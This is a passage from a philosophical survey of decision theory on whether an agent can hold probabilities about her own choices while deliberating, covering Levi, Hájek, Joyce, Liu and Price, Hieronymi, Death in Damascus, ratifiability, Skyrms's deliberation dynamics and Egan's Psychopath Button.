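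Rabinowicz grants all this, but he concludes that an agent can have a credence without a matching betting rate, since a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options. The decision theorist James Joyce agrees in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002), where he says that the argument shows only that option-credences are hard to measure. Bets distort other credences too. A stranger who offers a bet on a horse may know something about the horse. And someone who is fairly sure that nobody will offer her a bet today can't reveal how sure she is by responding to an offer.

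Rabinowicz even describes a way to measure, in principle, an agent's credence that she will choose an option B. She agrees to a stake and a price for a bet on B, and the other party decides afterwards whether she must buy the bet or sell it. Since she has no idea whether she will be buying or selling, the agreement gives her no motive to do B or to avoid it. Suppose her credence in B is 0.3 and the stake is 10. At a price of 4 she would expect to lose 1 if she had to buy, and at a price of 2 she would expect to lose 1 if she had to sell. If she judges the agreement by the worse of the two cases, she accepts only a price of 3, and dividing that by the stake gives her credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is very rare, and that other rules for choosing under ignorance, including Levi's own, give different results.

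Levi answers that he always meant the argument to be conditional on equating credences with betting rates. Liu and Price explain why someone might accept that condition. They suggest that in Ramsey's theory we can picture an agent's choices as a bank of switches that she sets on or off, and her credences as whatever best explains the pattern. A switch for betting on the position of another switch just adds a reward for setting the other switch a certain way, so we can learn from it what she prefers but not what she expects.

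The argument therefore works within Ramsey's theory, as Liu and Price say. It has little force against Rabinowicz and Joyce, who think an agent can have a credence that no bet would reveal.

### A credence with no work to do

Spohn's other argument, which doesn't depend on bets, is that a decision maker chooses the act she likes most, regardless of how probable that act is. He therefore sees no point in attributing to her probabilities for her own acts.

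Joyce agrees with much of this. He thinks that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A", and that the probability of an act should never be used to calculate its expected utility. He calls such probabilities "a kind of epiphenomena", meaning that they accompany the explanatory factors but explain nothing themselves. But he thinks an agent must have them. To see an act as under her control, she must be certain that she will do it if she decides to. Joyce also thinks that her credences about what she will decide help to cause her action. If she has a credence that she will decide to do the act, then she also has a credence that she will do it.

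Liu and Price reply that the agent's certainty is only conditional. She can be sure that she will order the red if she decides to, without having a credence about whether she will decide to. This answers part of Joyce's case, but not the part about causes, which depends on how deliberation actually works.

Rabinowicz replies to Spohn that an agent can have a credence even if it is useless for some purpose. Suppose that on Monday the diner was 80% confident that she would order red on Friday, because she had nearly always done so. When she opens the menu on Friday evening, she still remembers those dinners, and opening it gives her no reason to think them less relevant. If the 80% credence does no harm, she seems to have no reason to give it up. He also thinks option-credences can be useful, for instance in deciding which options deserve much thought.

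A defender could say that the diner keeps the credence but shuts it out of the part of her mind that makes the choice. Rabinowicz thinks this version of the thesis is more plausible than the claim that she can't predict at all, though he still asks why she would need to shut out something harmless. Howard Sobel, in a comment that Rabinowicz prints, doubts that the credence disappears while she deliberates. If someone interrupted her to ask what she would choose, she could switch to that question and would find that she already had an opinion. Sobel wrote that nobody would say this opinion had just sprung into being "except for the sake of maintaining an argument".

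Spohn told Rabinowicz that using option-credences to decide, for example, where to direct one's attention belongs to a theory of how people deliberate, which decision theory was never meant to be. Levi concedes that an agent could have option-credences while deliberating, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" because he thinks credences are meant to help determine the expected values of options, and these credences can't do that.

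With that concession, the argument supports only the claim that the diner's opinion about what she will order should not count for or against ordering the red, a claim Joyce already accepts. It no longer supports the stronger claim that she has no such opinion.

### How Levi's options disappear

Levi's own argument returns to the agent who can do A, worth 5, or B, worth 3, but the bet is now on A, the better act. He treats the act and the bet as a single choice among four combinations. With a stake of 10 and a price of 9, they are worth:

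| | She takes the bet on A | She declines it |
|---|---|---|
| She does A | 6 | 5 |
| She does B | −6 | 3 |

Her best choice is to take the bet and do A. The same holds at a price of 9.99, and even at 10 she loses nothing by taking the bet, since she can make sure she wins it. She is therefore willing to pay the whole stake, so her betting rate is 1. If credences are betting rates, she is certain that she will do A and won't do B.

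By the weak thesis, an option that she is certain not to take is not an option for her, so she can choose only A. In every other decision, too, anything worse than the best would not be an option. But the rules of rational choice are for determining which of an agent's options to reject, and if she never has an inferior option, she never has anything to reject. Levi sees no contradiction in this, but he thinks it would make any worthwhile account of rational choice impossible, and he avoids it by denying that she has option-credences.

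Rabinowicz argues that an agent who is willing to both bet on A and do A may not be willing to take the bet by itself. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow truck may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will change lanes. The agent may be unwilling to pay 10 for a chance of winning 10 if she has any doubt that she will do A. Her credence in A depends on what she would pay for the bet by itself.

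Levi replies that the agent has no reason to consider the bet by itself. Both the act and the bet are up to her, so she can choose them together and be sure of carrying out both. If she has to wonder whether she will do A after taking the bet, she is no longer treating A as something she is choosing. She is then betting on A as she would bet on a stranger's act, so the thesis doesn't apply to her.

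Levi is right that someone who controls both the bet and the act can choose them together. But then the price she would pay for the bet shows only that she prefers A to B and knows she can do A. Spohn concluded from this that such bets reveal no credence at all, and Rabinowicz can use the same point to argue that they don't reveal a credence of 1.

The collapse can also arise without bets. An agent who is certain she will choose rationally, and who has worked out that A is best, can conclude that she won't do B. Whether this removes B from her options is controversial. Someone crossing a bridge may be sure she won't jump off it and still be able to jump. Rabinowicz mentions a milder rule, under which an act stops being an option only if the agent believes she wouldn't do it even after deliberating about it.

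Most people also lack the certainty the argument requires. The diner may be 95% confident that she will choose sensibly, which leaves every wine on the list a serious possibility. Until she has compared the wines, she doesn't know which choice is sensible. The argument is a bigger problem for a program that can prove what it will do.

### What will I do, and what should I do?

Liu and Price defend the thesis without relying on bets, starting from a fact about belief that Richard Moran discusses in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). If someone asks me whether I believed yesterday that it would rain, I try to remember my state of mind, but if they ask whether I believe it is raining now, I look out of the window. I answer the question about my belief by answering a question about the weather. Philosophers call this transparency, because I look through the question about myself to the one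 about the world.

Moran thinks the same holds for action. When I am free to choose, I answer "What am I going to do?" by asking what I have most reason to do. I then know what I will do because I have decided to do it, while other people have to work it out from evidence. Liu and Price conclude that while I am deliberating, knowing by deciding replaces knowing from evidence, so I have no credence about my choice that rests on evidence such as my past behavior.

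One example used to support this view involves a guest at a bed and breakfast. Every morning the owner asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a forecast, which he keeps getting wrong. Eventually she sarcastically asks whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it today. He can't answer the second question separately, because as soon as he tries, he is deciding about toast again.

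He might have trouble predicting his choice only because he can't think about two things at once. In that case a faster mind, or an assistant on his phone that had tracked his breakfasts, would solve the problem. Liu and Price think there is also a deeper obstacle. The assistant could forecast his order, but it would not share responsibility for his decision, so its forecast would not be his own answer to the question of what to order.

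In passages that Liu and Price quote, Hájek finds it strange that the person with the most evidence about a choice should be the only one without a credence about it. Onlookers can estimate what Hájek will order, and he knows everything they know about him and more, including which way he is leaning. He also imagines someone who learns a great deal about an unnamed person's decision, forms a credence about what that person will do, and then discovers that she is that person. He thinks it would be odd if her credence suddenly vanished.

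Liu and Price reply that gaps of this kind are common. An airport arrivals board shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning. A detective who was 75% confident at lunch that the butler was guilty, and is now reconsidering in light of new evidence, has no current credence about it. Someone who knows more than the onlookers may be the only one with something to reconsider, and so the only one with a gap. A person who discovers that a decision is hers can now learn the answer by deciding, but while she is deciding she cannot also learn it by prediction.

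The comparison with the detective is doubtful because she suspends her credence in response to new evidence about the butler, whereas the guest may have no new evidence about his breakfasts. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and use transparency to explain it. But transparency doesn't obviously rule out learning about oneself by observation, even for beliefs. Someone can conclude from accident statistics that flying is safe, yet notice from her sweating palms that part of her doesn't believe it. Similarly, the guest can notice while making up his mind that he has ordered toast every day this week.

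Hájek also points out that a bookmaker who takes bets on my choice does not insult my freedom, so it is unclear why I should insult it by doing the same. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, replies with an example of two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. One has to win a place in a lottery, and the other has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the second would be mistaken to think about her training as the first thinks about the lottery, because whether she trains is up to her. She can still use the 30% figure, for example to decide how much support she will need.

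Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. But her example is about a runner's months of training, and Levi would let the runner predict most of that because it is a series of later choices. The example therefore supports Marušić's view of resolutions more than it supports a ban on predicting the choice one is making now.

### How much of the dispute is about words

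Liu and Price think many people in this debate are talking past one another. Their best example is Joyce's disagreement with Levi. Joyce follows David Velleman in regarding an intention as partly a belief about what one will do. As an option comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that she will decide on it, and this confidence tends to bring about that decision. Joyce calls this prediction because the agent is forming beliefs about her own choice. Levi calls it deciding and reserves "prediction" for forecasts based on evidence. Joyce agrees that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, so their positions are much closer than they sound.

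Other words cause similar trouble. Philosophers may disagree about whether an agent who remembers her credence from before she began to deliberate still has that credence or has only a record of it. She may form several expectations about her choice during deliberation if "deliberation" means the whole process of reaching a decision, but none if it means a single moment of weighing reasons. And if the guest and his phone together count as one agent, that agent can predict what it will order while it is choosing.

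The diagnosis fits Joyce and Levi well, but Joyce still differs from Liu and Price. Joyce says that the agent need not match her beliefs to the earlier evidence, which suggests that she could. Liu and Price say that she has no such option, because she has stopped treating the question as one about evidence. They also raise a difficulty for Joyce with the example of a coin that has a sentence on each face saying that the coin has landed with that face up. Whichever sentence lands face up makes itself true, yet we can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. So the fact that a belief about one's choice makes itself true doesn't explain why one may ignore the evidence, which Liu and Price attribute to transparency instead.

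The diagnosis fits Rabinowicz and Hájek less well. They use "credence" to mean an ordinary degree of confidence that responds to evidence, and they think a rational agent can have one about her choice while she is still making it. Liu and Price say she can't, even in that sense of the word. Agreeing on definitions would clarify this disagreement but not end it.

Whether an agent can predict her own choice can also affect what she should do. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever she expects to do. But in the other predictor problem, from Soares and Levinstein, CDT's ranking of the acts depends on what she expects to do. If she has no credence about that, CDT's formula lacks a probability it needs.

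## Why others hold that an agent can and should have such probabilities

### What option-credences are for

Hájek gives several reasons for keeping option-credences, one of which is that CDT sometimes needs the probability of an agent's own act. The most basic reason is that credences measure how unsure someone is, and a person who is still choosing is unsure what she will do. She can also compare how likely her options are. In Hájek's restaurant example, a diner who hasn't settled on a wine can judge that she is more likely to drink the red than to drink the red and then port, and far more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol, which is also on offer.

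Such credences can change sensibly before the agent has decided. In another of his examples, someone is weighing job offers from two universities when one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. The candidate hasn't decided yet, but she will naturally think herself more likely than before to take that job.

Hájek also lists uses for option-credences in theories of choice, some more convincing than others. EDT is usually read as needing them to calculate conditional credences as ratios, but Hájek prefers to treat conditional credences as basic, and EDT can then do without the ratio. CDT is a better example, because without an option-credence, an agent facing Newcomb's boxes can still rank her options but can't say what either is worth, and in some other problems she may be unable to rank them at all.

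Probabilities for one's own acts are also used in game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on a signal, as drivers at a crossing act on a traffic light, and the standard presentation assumes that each player knows how probable everyone's acts are, including her own. A trembling-hand equilibrium allows for a tiny probability that any player, including oneself, will slip and do something unintended. Defenders of the ban on such probabilities can answer that players don't choose their slips, so the ban need not cover them. They can also say that the probability of a player's act is only what the other players believe about her. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) describes a reading of this kind, due to the game theorist Robert Aumann, but notes that someone deciding alone has no other player to hold the belief.

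Option-credences matter most in theories that treat deliberation itself as a process of revising them until they settle.

### A gap that spreads

The ban on option-credences also took away the student's overall credence that she would pass her exam. Hájek thinks such losses would be everywhere. If he is choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, the ban means he can't have a credence that she will worry.

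The same thing happens in a shop. Suppose a woman is in a bakery an hour before it closes, deciding whether to buy a rye loaf. Two are left. She knows from many earlier evenings how many other customers are likely to want one:

| Other customers who want rye | Probability | If she buys a loaf | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Some left | Some left |
| One | 0.3 | Sold out | Some left |
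| Two or more | 0.2 | Sold out | Sold out |

The probability that the shop will run out is 0.5 if she buys a loaf and 0.2 if she doesn't. With q as her credence that she will buy one, her overall credence that it will run out is

0.5 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.3 × q.

On her way in, she thought it 40% likely that she would buy rye, so her credence that the shop would run out was 0.32, and anyone who knows this figure can work backwards to q = 0.4. If she can't have a credence about buying the loaf, she must give up her credence about the shop as soon as she starts to decide, though she has learned nothing about the bread or the other customers. Once she has decided, she has a credence about the shop again, which is 0.5 if she has chosen to buy rye and 0.2 if she hasn't.

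Hájek points out that neither change follows the standard rule for revising credences, which is to adopt the credences one already had conditional on what one has just learned. Nothing she learned explains the loss. She does later learn what she has decided, but the usual form of the rule applies only if what she learns already had a positive probability for her, and under the ban her decision had no probability. The ban also leaves her without probabilities for events that depend on her decision, such as whether a customer who arrives at closing time will go home without rye.

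A defender of the ban can say that the loss is small. To choose whether to buy the loaf, the agent needs only the figures 0.5 and 0.2, which the ban leaves her. She can also say that the overall probability lies between them, and she will have decided in a minute anyway. This is a good answer about bread, but the woman with two job offers may take weeks to decide. Meanwhile, she may want to know how likely it is that her partner will have to look for work in a new city. Under the ban, she either has no opinion about this for weeks, or loses her opinion each time she thinks about the offers and regains it when she stops.

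The gap can also affect credences about other people. One of the two prisoners thinks her partner is 80% likely to choose as she does, so her credence that he will confess is 0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q), where q is her credence that she will. Under the ban she can say only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Hájek credits another example to Yoaav Isaacs, in which someone knows all about the decisions that two people face, and knows that she is one of them but not which. If she had credences about both people's choices, she would have one about her own, which the ban forbids. She has no reason to predict one person and not the other, so it seems that she can't predict either.

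The ban can also conflict with the Principal Principle, a widely accepted rule that someone who knows the objective chance of an event should adopt that chance as her credence. If the diner somehow learned, while still choosing, that there was a 70% chance of her ordering the red, the rule would require her to have a credence of 0.7 that she will order it, which the ban forbids.

Hájek acknowledges that defenders of the ban can consistently accept all of these consequences. But it was plausible because people seem to have a special relation to their own acts, and it is much harder to believe that someone has no opinion about what a shop will sell because they are choosing whether to buy bread.

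### Believing ahead of the evidence

Joyce thinks that beliefs about one's own act help to explain the act but not to justify it. Fernandes (2016) discusses his view in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, using the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. If she goes to bed and we ask why, we may be asking for her reason, which might be that she has to get up early, or for what caused her to go, which was her decision. Joyce thinks that to see herself as the cause of what she does, Tamsin must have beliefs about what she is deciding and what will follow from it. If she thought that someone had glued her to her armchair, she could want to go to bed but could not see going as up to her.

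Liu and Price question Joyce's claim that a prediction of one's act is never a reason for the act. Someone might do what she predicted just to prove herself right. They call this reason "somewhat 'self-satisfied'", but not obviously absurd. But they add that her reason would then be that she had made the prediction, not the credence itself.

Joyce also holds that these beliefs may go beyond the evidence. Suppose that Tamsin stayed up reading on nine of the last ten nights. Based on her record, her credence that she will go to bed should be about 0.1. Yet as she thinks about the morning, she may become certain that she will. Joyce himself raises the worry that she has changed her mind about a matter of fact without learning anything about it.

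Joyce answers, in passages that Liu and Price quote, that a belief about one's own decision helps to make itself true. Tamsin's growing confidence that she will decide to go to bed helps to bring that decision about, so it is also evidence that she will make it. When she is certain, she has decided. Her belief therefore fits the evidence she has at each step, which includes her own growing confidence, even though it goes beyond the evidence she had before she began deliberating. Joyce allows this freedom only for choices that the agent is making now, about acts that she thinks depend entirely on her decision. Tamsin can't use it to become certain that she will be going to bed early next month.

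In his 2009 slides, Joyce says that during deliberation an agent's probabilities for her own choices are "just predictions about future behavior", which she bases on how strongly she is motivated so far. He thinks they stop being simple predictions only when deliberation has settled. This suggests that he and the defenders of the ban disagree about more than the word "prediction", though Liu and Price think the dispute is about little more than that.

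Fernandes objects that someone doesn't have grounds to form a belief just because it will be true once she holds it. Tamsin would have been equally right if she had become certain that she would stay up. Or suppose a patient will recover if he believes he will, and won't if he believes he won't. He will be right whichever he believes, but that gives him no evidence for either belief beforehand. He can't simply pick one, either, because people generally can't believe things at will. Fernandes argues that accounts like Joyce's depend on an ability of this kind without explaining it.

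Joyce can reply that Tamsin doesn't pick her belief arbitrarily, because her confidence depends on how good the options look to her. The early start is a reason for her to go to bed, but Fernandes can still ask why it is also a reason to believe that she will. Marušić accepts that reasons for acting can support such beliefs directly. Joyce hoped to find evidence for them instead, but Fernandes's objection shows that this evidence becomes available only after the belief has begun to form.

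The objection doesn't affect ordinary option-credences based on evidence. Fernandes thinks an agent can have these credences while choosing, and that they can help the agent make other plans before deciding. She requires only that each option remain a serious possibility, so the agent can't be certain which one they will choose.

### Certain and still undecided

Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision*, an April draft, that an agent can be certain of a choice and still make it. She distinguishes the question whether one will do something from the question whether to do it, because different reasons bear on each. A player may conclude that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or she may decide to lose it to save her strength. She expects to lose in both cases, but she has decided to lose only in the second, since no amount of evidence that she will lose amounts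 to a decision to throw the match.

Many philosophers think that someone who is certain what she will do has nothing left to decide. Hieronymi replies that they have confused being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it:

| | Her decision makes no difference | It depends on her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | She will die someday | She will marry her partner |
| Uncertain | A genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming terminal | She may order the red or the white |

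The person with the genetic condition doesn't know whether it will develop, but she has no decision to make about it. The person who is certain that she will marry her partner still has to decide, because the wedding won't happen unless she agrees to it. She is certain of the wedding because she is certain that she will agree. She would be foolish to treat the wedding like her eventual death, which will come whatever she decides.

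An opponent can reply that this woman has already made up her mind. Her certainty would then be the knowledge that comes with deciding rather than a prediction, and defenders of the ban accept that kind of knowledge. Hieronymi concedes part of this. If the woman predicts her answer from the same facts that convince her best friend, she is thinking about her own reasons for marrying, and she may end up deciding in the process.

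Hieronymi therefore looks for a case in which the certainty comes from somewhere else. Suppose a woman is considering whether to adopt a child, and a friend who knows her very well is confident that she will. The woman trusts this friend completely. She admits that she knows she will adopt, and she may even begin to plan on it. But she hasn't made the decision, because it is complicated and she doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way her friend expects her to.

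The woman's certainty that she will adopt a child seems to rest on evidence, even while she is deciding, rather than to be a decision. If her friend admitted she was only guessing, the certainty would disappear, but a decision to adopt could survive. And if someone asked the woman why she was certain, she would mention her friend's good judgement, which is not a reason to adopt. The opponent may insist that the certainty lapses whenever she weighs the reasons for herself. Hieronymi thinks the reverse is true, because as the woman comes to see why she should adopt, she will be more impressed by how well her friend knows her.

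In Hieronymi's other, more fanciful example, a woman pays neuroscientists who have put a chip in her brain to make sure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold day, shortly before 7:30, she decides to stay on the couch. She still expects to go, because she expects the scientists to change her mind, and at 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes. While she is on the couch, her certainty that she will walk can't come from a decision to walk, because she has decided to stay. But her 7:30 decision is still in the future, and most defenders of the ban would let her predict a later choice. The example counts against them only if she is still certain at 7:30, while she is changing her mind. Hieronymi sees no reason why she would lose her certainty, but an opponent could disagree. The adoption case is more persuasive because the woman in it is already deliberating about the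 choice her friend has predicted.

That case also has a weakness, because few people trust a friend without any doubt. If the woman is only 97% confident that she will adopt, she is still a counterexample to the claim that deliberating agents have no credences about their options, but not to Levi's weak thesis or Fernandes's condition, which rule out only certainty.

Liu and Price can also reply that, because of transparency, the woman doesn't have two separate questions to answer. Hieronymi thinks the woman can regard it as settled that she will adopt while the question of whether to adopt is still open. The example favors Hieronymi on this point, because the friend's word can settle whether the woman will adopt without giving her any reason to adopt.

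### When to heed evidence about oneself

In these cases, the agent expects to do what she has good reason to do. Vavova is more interested in people who have evidence that they will fail. She thinks Hájek overlooks a real problem about how such people should use their credences about their own acts. In Vavova's example, a marathon runner who had kept only 30% of her resolutions could use that figure to plan her training but could not treat it like the odds in a lottery.

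The same advice applies to a smoker who wants to quit. If she ignores how often people fail, she may try to stop all at once, with no support and in the middle of a stressful month. But if she concludes from the statistics that she will keep smoking and might as well not try, she may cause her own failure.

Vavova also discusses the case of women in philosophy. She cites an estimate that women held 16.6% of full-time jobs in the field, and says that women are more likely than men to leave it at each stage. A student who treated such figures as a forecast might give up, while a teacher who told her they didn't matter would be misleading her. On Vavova's view, the student can use them to find out what obstacles to expect and what support she will need.

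Her view matters most when an act is hard to carry out. It has little bearing on the diner's choice of wine, because ordering the red takes no effort and predicting that she will order it is unlikely to discourage her.

Vavova is less sure what credence the runner should have, and sketches two possibilities. One is that the runner can accept that her objective chance of running the marathon is 30% and still be more than 30% confident that she will, since whether she runs is up to her. This would violate the Principal Principle. It also leaves open how much more confident she may be, and if she bet at odds that matched her higher credence, a bookmaker who knew her record would expect to profit.

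Alternatively, perhaps she should accept the 30% figure but hold it less firmly than she would in a lottery. This is reasonable, because a few past resolutions are weaker evidence than a known number of lottery tickets. But the same applies to the bookmaker, so it doesn't explain why an agent should treat the evidence differently from an observer.

Hieronymi thinks that evidence of one's own weakness can serve both as a basis for prediction and as a warning of difficulty. She suspects that she disagrees with Marušić, who would use it only as a warning. In one of her examples, a parent believes that she should let her child cry, but knows that she will give in. The parent can accept this prediction and leave the child with her partner. Hieronymi thinks that when no such arrangement is possible, an agent may have to settle for the next-best result, as Professor Procrastinate does by declining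 the review.

Such a prediction can justify only some actions. Hieronymi discusses two cases from the philosopher Stephen White about Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and has just learned an embarrassing one about a friend. In the first, Pierre reasons that he will almost certainly reveal the secret eventually, so he may as well do it now, when it will impress a popular crowd. In the second, he reveals it now because he expects that he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would hurt his friend much more.

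White objects only to the first Pierre, who uses his own weakness as an opportunity to get something a loyal friend would have to give up. Hieronymi similarly thinks that someone who can't rely on herself should still choose the next-best plan for the kinds of reasons she would want to act on if she could. Impressing people isn't a good reason for Pierre to betray his friend, even though he expects to betray him anyway.

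## Letting the probability of one's own choice guide the choice

Professor Procrastinate can treat a forecast of her own behavior as a fixed number in her calculation. In some problems the forecast changes, because the result of the calculation affects what the agent expects to do, which then changes the result.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the best-known problem of this kind into decision theory in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), one of the papers that introduced CDT. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Versions of the story go back at least to the ninth century.

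Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if he is in the city named in the book, and nothing he does now can change the entry. The man knows all this and has to decide whether to stay or go.

Suppose the book is right about 90% of the people who go to Aleppo and 90% of those who stay in Damascus. Surviving is worth 1, dying is worth 0, and the trip costs 0.1. Let p be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then

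0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

If he stays, he survives if Death is in Aleppo. If he goes, he survives if Death is in Damascus, but he pays for the trip. By CDT's formula,

- U(Aleppo) = (0.9 − 0.8p) − 0.1 = 0.8 − 0.8p
- U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

| Credence p that he will go to Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
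| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Aleppo looks better when p is below 0.4375, and Damascus looks better when p is above it. If the man expects to stay, he has a reason to leave, but once he expects to leave, he has a reason to stay. Philosophers call this decision instability.

EDT steadily recommends staying. Whichever city he chooses, he has a 10% chance of surviving, so staying is worth 0.1 and going is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 after the cost of the trip. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same answer in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), for a version in which Death is never wrong and the trip costs $1,000. They object that a man who follows CDT behaves as though Death could predict everything he does except this last decision.

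A defender of CDT can reply that the man doesn't believe this. He thinks Death has probably foreseen his final decision too, so Aleppo looks worse to him as soon as he leans towards it. His problem is that each time he takes the prediction into account, he has a reason to change his mind.

### Ratifiable options

In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Richard Jeffrey proposed testing whether an option is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best when the agent supposes they have decided on it. In *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1990) calls ratifiability an equilibrium concept, because an agent who has settled on a ratifiable option has no reason to switch.

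In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because it looks $1,000 better than taking one whichever choice the agent supposes she has decided on. Jeffrey hoped that the ratifiability test would let an evidential theory recommend two-boxing.

The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option. If he supposes that he has decided to go, going is worth 0 and staying is worth 0.9. If he supposes that he has decided to stay, staying is worth 0.1 and going is worth 0.8. If only ratifiable acts were rational, both staying and going would be irrational for him.

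Harper suggested in 1986 that the man in Death in Damascus could let chance decide where he goes. When the trip costs nothing, tossing a fair coin is ratifiable, although choosing either city outright is not. But the man may have no coin, and Paul Weirich imagined a version of the case in which Death interrupts his other appointments to hunt down anyone who randomizes. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, adds that we should be wary of solving a decision problem by giving the agent options that the problem did not include.

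### Deliberating in small steps

Brian Skyrms takes another approach in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). He represents an undecided agent by her credences about which option she will choose, calls these credences her state of indecision, and lets her revise them a little at a time. One of his rules for revising them, the Nash map, adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

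1. The agent works out the expected utility of each option from her current credences.
2. She averages these utilities, weighting each by her credence that she will take the option. The result is the value of the status quo.
3. If an option is better than the status quo, she records the difference, which Skyrms calls the option's covetability, or Cov. Every other option has a covetability of 0.
4. She replaces her credence P(A) in each option A with (k × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + the sum of all the covetabilities).
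5. She adjusts her other beliefs to match and starts again.

The constant k sets how slowly she moves. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, calls it the index of caution.

Suppose that k is 1 and the man starts with p = 0.2. Aleppo is worth 0.64 to him and Damascus 0.26, so the status quo is worth 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.336. The covetability of Aleppo is 0.64 − 0.336 = 0.304, and that of Damascus is 0. His new credence that he will go to Aleppo is

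(0.2 + 0.304) / (1 + 0.304) ≈ 0.387.

He now thinks it likelier than before that Death will be in Aleppo, so his next step is smaller. If he had started out nearly sure that he would go, he would have moved the other way:

| Step | p, starting at 0.2 | p, starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.474 |

Both columns approach 0.4375. At that value, the two cities and the status quo are all worth 0.45, so nothing is covetable and the rule leaves his credences unchanged. A state of indecision that the rule doesn't change is an equilibrium of deliberation.

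His path depends on how cautious he is. With k = 10, his first step would take him only from 0.2 to 0.224. With k = 0.1, he would jump from 0.2 to about 0.80, then back to about 0.14, and would keep oscillating. Armendt notes that a deliberator who moves in separate steps may oscillate, while one who moves continuously is sure to reach equilibrium in this problem.

Skyrms allows other rules, provided that they "seek the good". Such a rule raises the agent's credence only in options better than the status quo, and raises her total credence in those options. Arntzenius, in *No Regrets* (2008), shows that there is always at least one equilibrium if the options and states are finite in number and the rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the old credences makes only a small change in the new ones. With two options, we can plot the new value of p against the old one. Because the curve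 has no gaps and stays between 0 and 1, it must somewhere touch the diagonal on which the two values are equal.

### The Psychopath Button

Instability became a prominent objection to CDT after Andy Egan published *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007). In one of his cases, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Arntzenius calls him Johnny and supplies numbers. Pressing is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but his credence is 0.9 conditional on pressing and 0 conditional on not pressing.

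By CDT's formula, pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so it seems Johnny should press. But once he is sure that he will, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and the value of pressing falls to −89. Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational because Johnny would confidently expect it to cause the worse outcome. Since CDT recommends pressing, Egan concludes that CDT is false.

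The figure of 8.9 depends on a forecast. If q is Johnny's credence that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9q. For this to be 0.01, q must be about 0.011. So pressing looks good to him only because he is almost certain that he won't do it. In general, pressing is worth

0.9q × (−100) + (1 − 0.9q) × 10 = 10 − 99q,

which equals the 0 he gets for not pressing when q = 10/99, or about 0.101. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 1/11. (Arntzenius prints 10/110 and 9/110, but the utilities he gives lead to the figures here.)

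Arntzenius thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. He names this maxim after Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien" and wants a theory that satisfies it. Johnny will regret deciding to press, because he will then think he is probably a psychopath. He will also regret deciding not to press, because he will then be sure that he isn't one and could safely have pressed. Arntzenius concludes that Johnny should end his deliberation at the equilibrium, with a credence of about 0.1 that he will press. On this view, which Arntzenius calls deliberational causal decision theory, an agent's final credences are her decision, and Arntzenius uses the theory to evaluate those credences rather than her acts. He admits that this "is odd, to say the least", but prefers it to saying that Johnny leaves the choice to a chance device, because people rarely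 have one, and someone who does has a different set of options.

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, reaches the same equilibrium by a different argument. He thinks an agent must use all the free information she has about what her acts would cause before she commits. When Johnny notices that he is inclined to press, he learns something about whether he is a psychopath, so he should reconsider. He keeps learning in this way until he reaches equilibrium. Joyce therefore thinks Egan misapplied CDT by making Johnny choose too soon. At equilibrium, pressing and not pressing are equally good, and Johnny may pick either.

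This removes CDT's advice to press, but it does not give Egan the verdict he wanted, that Johnny must not press. Armendt explains Egan's intuition with another of Egan's cases, in which Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. She would gain 10 if she hit him and lose 10 if she missed. She thinks she is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. When readers imagine Mary deciding to shoot, they infer that she has the lesion and will miss, so they judge that she should refrain. Armendt replies that these readers stop after one step of the deliberation. If Mary is about to refrain, she probably doesn't have the lesion, so by the same reasoning she should shoot.

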